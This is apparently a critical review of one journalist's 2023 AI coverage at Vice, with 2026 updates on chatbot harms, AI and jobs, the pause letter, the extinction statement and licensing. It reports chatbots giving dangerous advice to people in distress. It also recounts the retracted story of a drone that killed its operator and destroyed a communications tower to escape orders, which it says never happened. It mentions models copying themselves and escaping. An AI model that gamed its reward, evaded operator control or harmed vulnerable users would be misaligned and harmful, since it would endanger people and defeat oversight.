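Engadget's *Eating disorder helpline takes down chatbot after it dispenses dangerous advice* described the dismissals as "originally reported by Vice", although Xiang's own article cited NPR. Futurism cited Vice for the claim that NEDA was bringing its human staff back, but Meisenzahl found that NEDA no longer offered any help by phone or online chat. Mad in America's *Eating Disorder Helpline Disables Chatbot for ‘Harmful’ Responses After Firing Human Staff* reproduces the opening of Motherboard's second story, which wrongly dated the decision to unionise to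 early May. The vote took place on 17 March.

### Screenwriters, coders and the 80 per cent

NEDA's staff lost their jobs to a chatbot that could not do the work. Hollywood screenwriters feared something similar when they went on strike in May 2023. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, wanted to stop studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, treating AI text as source material, and training AI on writers' work. The studios offered annual meetings about technology instead.

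Vice's *GPT-4 Can’t Replace Striking TV Writers, But Studios Are Going to Try* includes remarks the screenwriter John August made to Vox about why source material mattered. Writers earn less for adapting existing material than for original work, so a studio could have AI produce a poor draft, call it source material, and pay a writer less to fix it. This threat does not depend on AI writing well, and August's point is a better argument than the article's general points about GPT-4's errors and biases.

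Xiang also photographed and interviewed strikers outside Netflix's New York offices for Vice's *Striking Writers Are on the Front Line of a Battle*. Both stories disclosed that the guild represented Vice's own unionised staff, and neither included an interview with the studios' negotiators. The Column complained in *As TV Writers Strike, US Media Uncritically Echoes Film Studio Execs’ Bogus* that many outlets had taken the threat of AI replacing writers at face value. Motherboard's headline was more sceptical than that coverage, but it still made a confident claim about what the studios would do. The strike lasted 148 days and ended with a collective agreement that Queen Mary University of London's *AI and Screenwriting* describes as the first in any creative industry to include rules on AI.

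The evidence in Vice's *Startups Are Already Using GPT-4 to Spend Less on Human Coders* comes from one founder, Joe Perkins, and is weaker than the headline suggests. Perkins had tweeted that a developer quoted him £5,000 and two weeks for some code that GPT-4 wrote in three hours for 11 cents. He told Motherboard that he was still working with the developer, who thought GPT-4 had saved two days. David Joyner of Georgia Tech compared GPT-4 to a calculator, useful to people who already have some expertise. gHacks (2023) repeated both men's hopes for education. Motherboard's next story on AI and jobs cited "startups" that were cutting their spending on developers, as if this were an established trend.

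That story covered *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), in which OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of 80 per cent of American workers. The paper measured "exposure", meaning whether a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. It did not separate tasks where AI would help workers from tasks where AI would replace them, and it gave no timetable. Vice introduced the estimate as a bet that most workers would have part of their jobs "automated", which the paper did not predict.

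Their main measure gave full weight to tasks that a model could speed up alone and half weight to tasks that needed extra software. An occupation could therefore reach the 10 per cent threshold if a fifth of its tasks needed software that did not yet exist. On this measure, 19 per cent of workers had at least half their tasks exposed. The human raters put the figure at 3 per cent for models without extra software and up to 49 per cent if every useful tool were available.

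Motherboard correctly explained the 50 per cent time saving and warned that OpenAI had an interest in making its products look disruptive. But it misread one result, describing the jobs with the "highest variance", such as graphic design, as less likely to be affected. Eloundou and colleagues meant that these jobs' exposure scores varied the most.

### Chatbot harm and jobs since 2023

Families have since taken cases like Pierre's to court. O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, reported that Joel Gavalas was suing Google, alleging that its chatbot had drawn his son Jonathan into worsening delusions before his suicide. In a statement reproduced in a Minnesota House of Representatives document, Google said Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. If so, a hotline message like the one Chai added is not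 always enough to prevent a suicide. 404 Media covered a separate suit against OpenAI over the death of Austin Gordon. ChatGPT had told him that he could keep talking to it "no matter what you do".

Lawmakers have begun to respond. In September 2025, a witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that chatbots posed "unacceptable risks" to children and teenagers. The next month, California's governor signed Senate Bill 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

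Far more people are now involved than in 2023. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cited OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, which would be about 1.35 million people. The estimate does not measure how many of them the chatbot helped or harmed. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* described a study in which clinical psychologists reviewed simulated therapy sessions and found five kinds of unethical behaviour, though the models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now old.

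OpenAI has returned to the subject of its 80 per cent estimate. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reported its finding that bookkeepers and others in the jobs easiest to automate had adopted AI for suitable tasks at three times the rate of people in safer occupations, but still used it for only a fraction of what it could theoretically do. The finding measures AI use and doesn't show how many people have lost their jobs. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against both overstating the immediate disruption and understating the long-run effect.

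## How did she cover claims about AI's powers and dangers?

Between March and June 2023, Xiang wrote about two public warnings over AI, a claim that GPT-4 was an early form of AGI, OpenAI's request for government licences, and a military drone that had supposedly turned on its operator. On the two warnings, she sided with researchers who think attention should go to the damage AI does now, such as bias, the taking of data and poor labour conditions.

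### The pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* put the number of signers at more than 30,000, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. People had falsely signed as Sam Altman, Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute removed the false names and stopped displaying new signatures while it checked them.

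Xiang also wrote that signatories of the letter had "walked back their positions", but her examples only partly support this. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Gary Marcus told Reuters that the letter "isn't perfect, but the spirit is right", which is an ordinary reservation. Xiang did not report that either man had withdrawn his name.

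Most of the story is criticism of the letter. The institute had cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper co-written by Emily Bender, as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. Bender objected that her paper was about people using current models to concentrate power, reproduce oppression and damage public information and the environment, not about AI becoming too powerful. Sasha Luccioni told Motherboard that the letter was "essentially misdirection" and that she would rather have rules on disclosing training data and on where companies may use these models.

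Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected on more practical grounds. He expected exaggerated talk of danger to make companies lock their models down further, which would make it harder for outsiders to address security flaws. He called some of the letter's questions "nonsense", but he described the long-term concerns as "valid" and complained that people had used them to divert attention.

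Xiang quoted two defenders of the letter from a press conference. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said governments needed the six months to understand and audit the systems, and he worried about concentrated power and the effect on democracy. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the current risk was losing control to "a bunch of unelected people in tech companies". This is close to Bender's concern about power, but Xiang did not mention the similarity. She wrote that the two men's comments had "hints of fear-mongering" and addressed no concrete measure beyond the pause, although she had already quoted the letter's request for shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit.

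She was also unfair to longtermism, which she called "a kind of secular religion" that preaches seeking massive wealth to spend on problems in the far future. Longtermism is the ethical view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do. Getting rich to give the money away is a separate idea that some longtermists share. Someone who thinks AI might kill people alive today can also object to it without being a longtermist.

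### The extinction statement

The second warning, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, came on 30 May 2023. Its signers, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said a long list of proposals would have diluted the message, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

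Xiang's story appeared the same day. Its headline, Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, continued "Are Trying to Find the Guy Who Did This", a joke from a television sketch about a man who pretends to look for the culprit when he is obviously the culprit himself. The argument of the article can be set out in four steps:

1. The signers make money from developing and investing in AI.
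2. Extinction by AI is hypothetical, while AI is already doing harm.
3. Talk of extinction draws attention away from that harm, much of which the signers caused.
4. The statement is therefore a misdirection that serves its signers.

Most of the criticism came from interviews with Bender and Luccioni. Bender called the statement "a media stunt" that made the technology look more powerful than it was and hid harms such as exploitative labour and the theft of creative work. Luccioni said it helped companies like OpenAI distract the public from questions about data consent and the legality of their systems. Deborah Raji, a fellow at Mozilla, had asked on Twitter why something must threaten extinction to matter.

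Xiang also made the argument herself, calling the statement a "fear-mongering prediction" from "the exact same people who are financially benefiting" from AI. Apart from the statement and its introduction, she quoted nobody who took the risk seriously. Bender and Luccioni had already appeared in her coverage of OpenAI and the pause letter, and both are qualified to discuss how language models work and what they cost. But readers who relied on Motherboard would have had little idea why Bengio or Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, disagreed with them.

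Xiang also misread the statement. Her story opens by saying that the signers think AI is as likely to cause extinction as pandemics and nuclear war, but they had compared how much priority the risks should get, not how likely they are. She wrote that the statement assumed nothing could slow AI down, which it does not say. She also passed on Luccioni's question about whether a rise in Google's emissions between 2020 and 2021 was connected with language models "like Bard", although Google did not release Bard until 2023.

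### How good is the misdirection argument?

The first step holds for the executives but not for every signatory. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Andrew Barto, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and the cryptographer Martin Hellman, along with professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The organisers naturally picked their most impressive names, but it is hard to see what a climate scientist would gain from advertising OpenAI. Meta's leaders, who had a large business interest in AI, did not sign.

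Calling the danger of extinction hypothetical is a weak objection by itself. A full-scale nuclear war is also hypothetical, and few people would call it a distraction. The disagreement is about how likely the danger is, and Xiang's article includes no evidence of this from either side.

Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a newsletter essay from late 2024, challenges the general argument about motive but does not mention Xiang. It argues that if fear of extinction were good for business, the heads of the richest technology companies would be encouraging it, but most did the opposite. Mark Zuckerberg had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's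 existence, and he talked about extinction less as the company grew.

This is good evidence that Altman did not invent his concern to sell ChatGPT. The comparison with the technology giants is weaker evidence, because a young company selling the most advanced model may profit from a frightening reputation even if Amazon or Apple would not. The essay's stronger point is that a conflict of interest does not show a claim to be false. But a sincere warning can still be wrong or draw attention away from other problems.

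Whether this one did so is a factual question, and Xiang reported critics' opinions on it but no measurements. People can work on both present harms and extreme risks. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the statement, put present harms first but still discussed extreme risks. It asked why anyone should trust society to manage future dangers if society will not do the hard work on existing ones. The chatbots that gave dangerous advice to people in distress are a reasonable example, since their operators had failed at a much easier safety problem.

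Other outlets shared Motherboard's suspicion. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quoted Dylan Baker, a researcher at the institute Gebru founded, who called the statement "self-serving hype". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) asked why companies kept improving a technology that frightened them. Her editor, John Mecklin, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the warnings would be useful if they led governments to start managing AI's dangers.

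### "Sparks" of general intelligence

Xiang was equally sceptical when a company praised its technology. In March 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, released *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by its researchers Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues based on an early version of GPT-4. They wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete form of AGI. The summary line on Xiang's Vice story contrasted this "eyebrow-raising claim" with the model's "clear limitations".

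*New Microsoft paper claims GPT-4 shows "Sparks of AGI"* (Griffin, 2023), a later post, seems to contain much of the story and still includes a Microsoft statement "to Motherboard". GPT-4 had written a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with a rhyme on every line, and had drawn a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams. The researchers also reported that it could not tell when it was guessing, had trouble planning, and changed its answers when users reworded a question. Microsoft told Motherboard that it was "not focused on trying to achieve AGI".

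The post accuses the researchers of contradicting themselves, because they called GPT-4 "strikingly close to human-level" and then denied that it could do everything a human can. The two claims are compatible, since the first was about the tasks they had tried and the second was about all tasks. The post also wrongly says that the researchers relied on standard benchmarks. They devised new tasks, partly because they assumed GPT-4 might already have seen every existing benchmark. The post's criticism of secrecy is better supported, since even Microsoft's researchers did not have full details of GPT-4's training data.

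### The request for licences

On 16 May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’* quoted the central sentence of his written proposal, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), which called for licensing or registration of models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". He also wanted safety standards and independent audits.

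Xiang wrote that Altman had "played a card from the big tech lobbying handbook", a tactic in which a dominant company proposes rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech was more careful, telling her that OpenAI and Google "could" use licences to slow down new competitors. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies choose what they are accountable for and how anyone checks it. He preferred to start from the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights. Xiang called its five principles "regulations", but they had no legal force.

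The proposed licensing threshold partly answers the charge that licences would protect OpenAI from competition. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported that Altman wanted the standards to cover dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself and escaping onto the internet. A small company with an ordinary model would not have needed a licence, at least at first. But much would have depended on who set the threshold, and OpenAI would have had a strong voice in that decision. Critics outside the left were suspicious too. *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, from the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity, called the plan "Sam Altman's regulatory moat".

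The hearing also provides some evidence about whether talk of future dangers distracts from other subjects. Senators still asked about copyright and training data, but Xiang noted that Altman's three-point plan left both out.

Two years later he had changed his emphasis. Fortune (2025) reported him telling senators that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". He may simply have been adjusting his message to what each Congress wanted to hear. That explains the change better than the idea that he had wanted licences as a barrier, because OpenAI had more to protect by then.

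### The drone that never flew

On 1 June 2023, two days after the extinction story, Xiang and Matthew Gault reported that an AI-controlled drone had gone rogue and killed its human operator in a simulated US Air Force test. Their source was a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a London conference the week before. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, had published an account of the talk on its blog.

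According to that account, which The War Zone also quoted, Hamilton said "we were training it in simulation" to find and destroy missile sites. The drone earned points for each site, but the operator sometimes forbade a strike, so it killed the operator. When the trainers took away points for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give orders. The story is a textbook case of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people want and not just what they reward, which is probably why it appealed to two reporters on the subject.

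None of it had happened. The corrected article on Vice ends with notes recording three rounds of changes:

| Time of update | What Motherboard changed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June, 8:37 pm | Put quotation marks around "kills" and "killed" and added details | To stress that no real person had died |
| 2 June, 12:55 am | Rewrote the story and headline | The Air Force denied running such a simulation |
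| 2 June, 7:30 am | Rewrote both again | The society said Hamilton "misspoke" and had described a "thought experiment" |

Hamilton added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to know that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, but a thought experiment can show only that a failure is plausible, not that a machine has ever behaved that way.

The original mistake was Hamilton's or the society's. Hamilton was a named officer speaking about his own field, and the society had described the event as a "simulated test" before it withdrew the claim. The reporters asked his test wing for comment but published without a reply. The society was only repeating what Hamilton had said, so nobody had independently confirmed an extraordinary claim. The Air Force denied the claim within hours, and Motherboard would not have lost an exclusive by waiting, because the talk was already online.

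Motherboard corrected the story quickly and openly, and the new headline began with the retraction, but this could not change copies already posted elsewhere. Lead Stories' *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation* (2023) examined an Instagram post that used a screenshot of Motherboard's earlier headline. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, checked an Instagram video posted on 2 June in which the drone "had a mind of its own".

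A smaller correction also suggests haste. The article first said that a judge had been caught using ChatGPT in a court filing, when it was an attorney. It grouped that filing with Pierre's suicide as examples of "AI going rogue", though a chatbot that invents legal cases is making errors rather than disobeying orders. The article also explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that sacrifices everything to make paperclips, and cited a paper whose authors thought a catastrophe of this kind "likely". The mistaken story therefore gave Motherboard's readers a fuller account of why some researchers fear AI than the story about the researchers' own warning did.

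### The same dispute in 2026

Bender's claim that the signers were exaggerating their technology's power now looks the weakest. In December 2026, Schwartz (2026) reported in *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem* that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, saw the resulting proof as "crossing a threshold" and wanted safety to take priority. The extinction argument depends on AI becoming far more capable than it was when Xiang wrote. The proof and the hacking ability that OpenAI reported for Astra make that argument less speculative, but they don't show that an AI system would turn against people.

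The people asking for restraint have changed too. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares in their employers, so they still have a conflict of interest, but slower development could cost them money.

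Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a signer of the 2023 statement, has since supplied the detail it lacked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

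David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Riedl had used the same phrase in 2023, but he wanted rules that companies did not write. The Trump administration, by contrast, has opposed strong regulation of any kind. The charge is partly fair for any licensing system, since large companies can afford the paperwork. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would hold back whichever company was ahead and give the others time to catch up.

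Riedl's version applies better to OpenAI's latest idea. In *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, Faisal (2026) described a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree on limits they would not cross until safety monitoring catches up. They would measure progress by how well a model predicts text. Microsoft responded first, with a score for its own model on OpenAI's test. OpenAI had suggested the limits, the measure and the test, and the companies were reporting their own results.

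None of this resolves the complaint about present harms. For example, a 90-day wait between models would not get a data worker paid for a week's work that a client had rejected.
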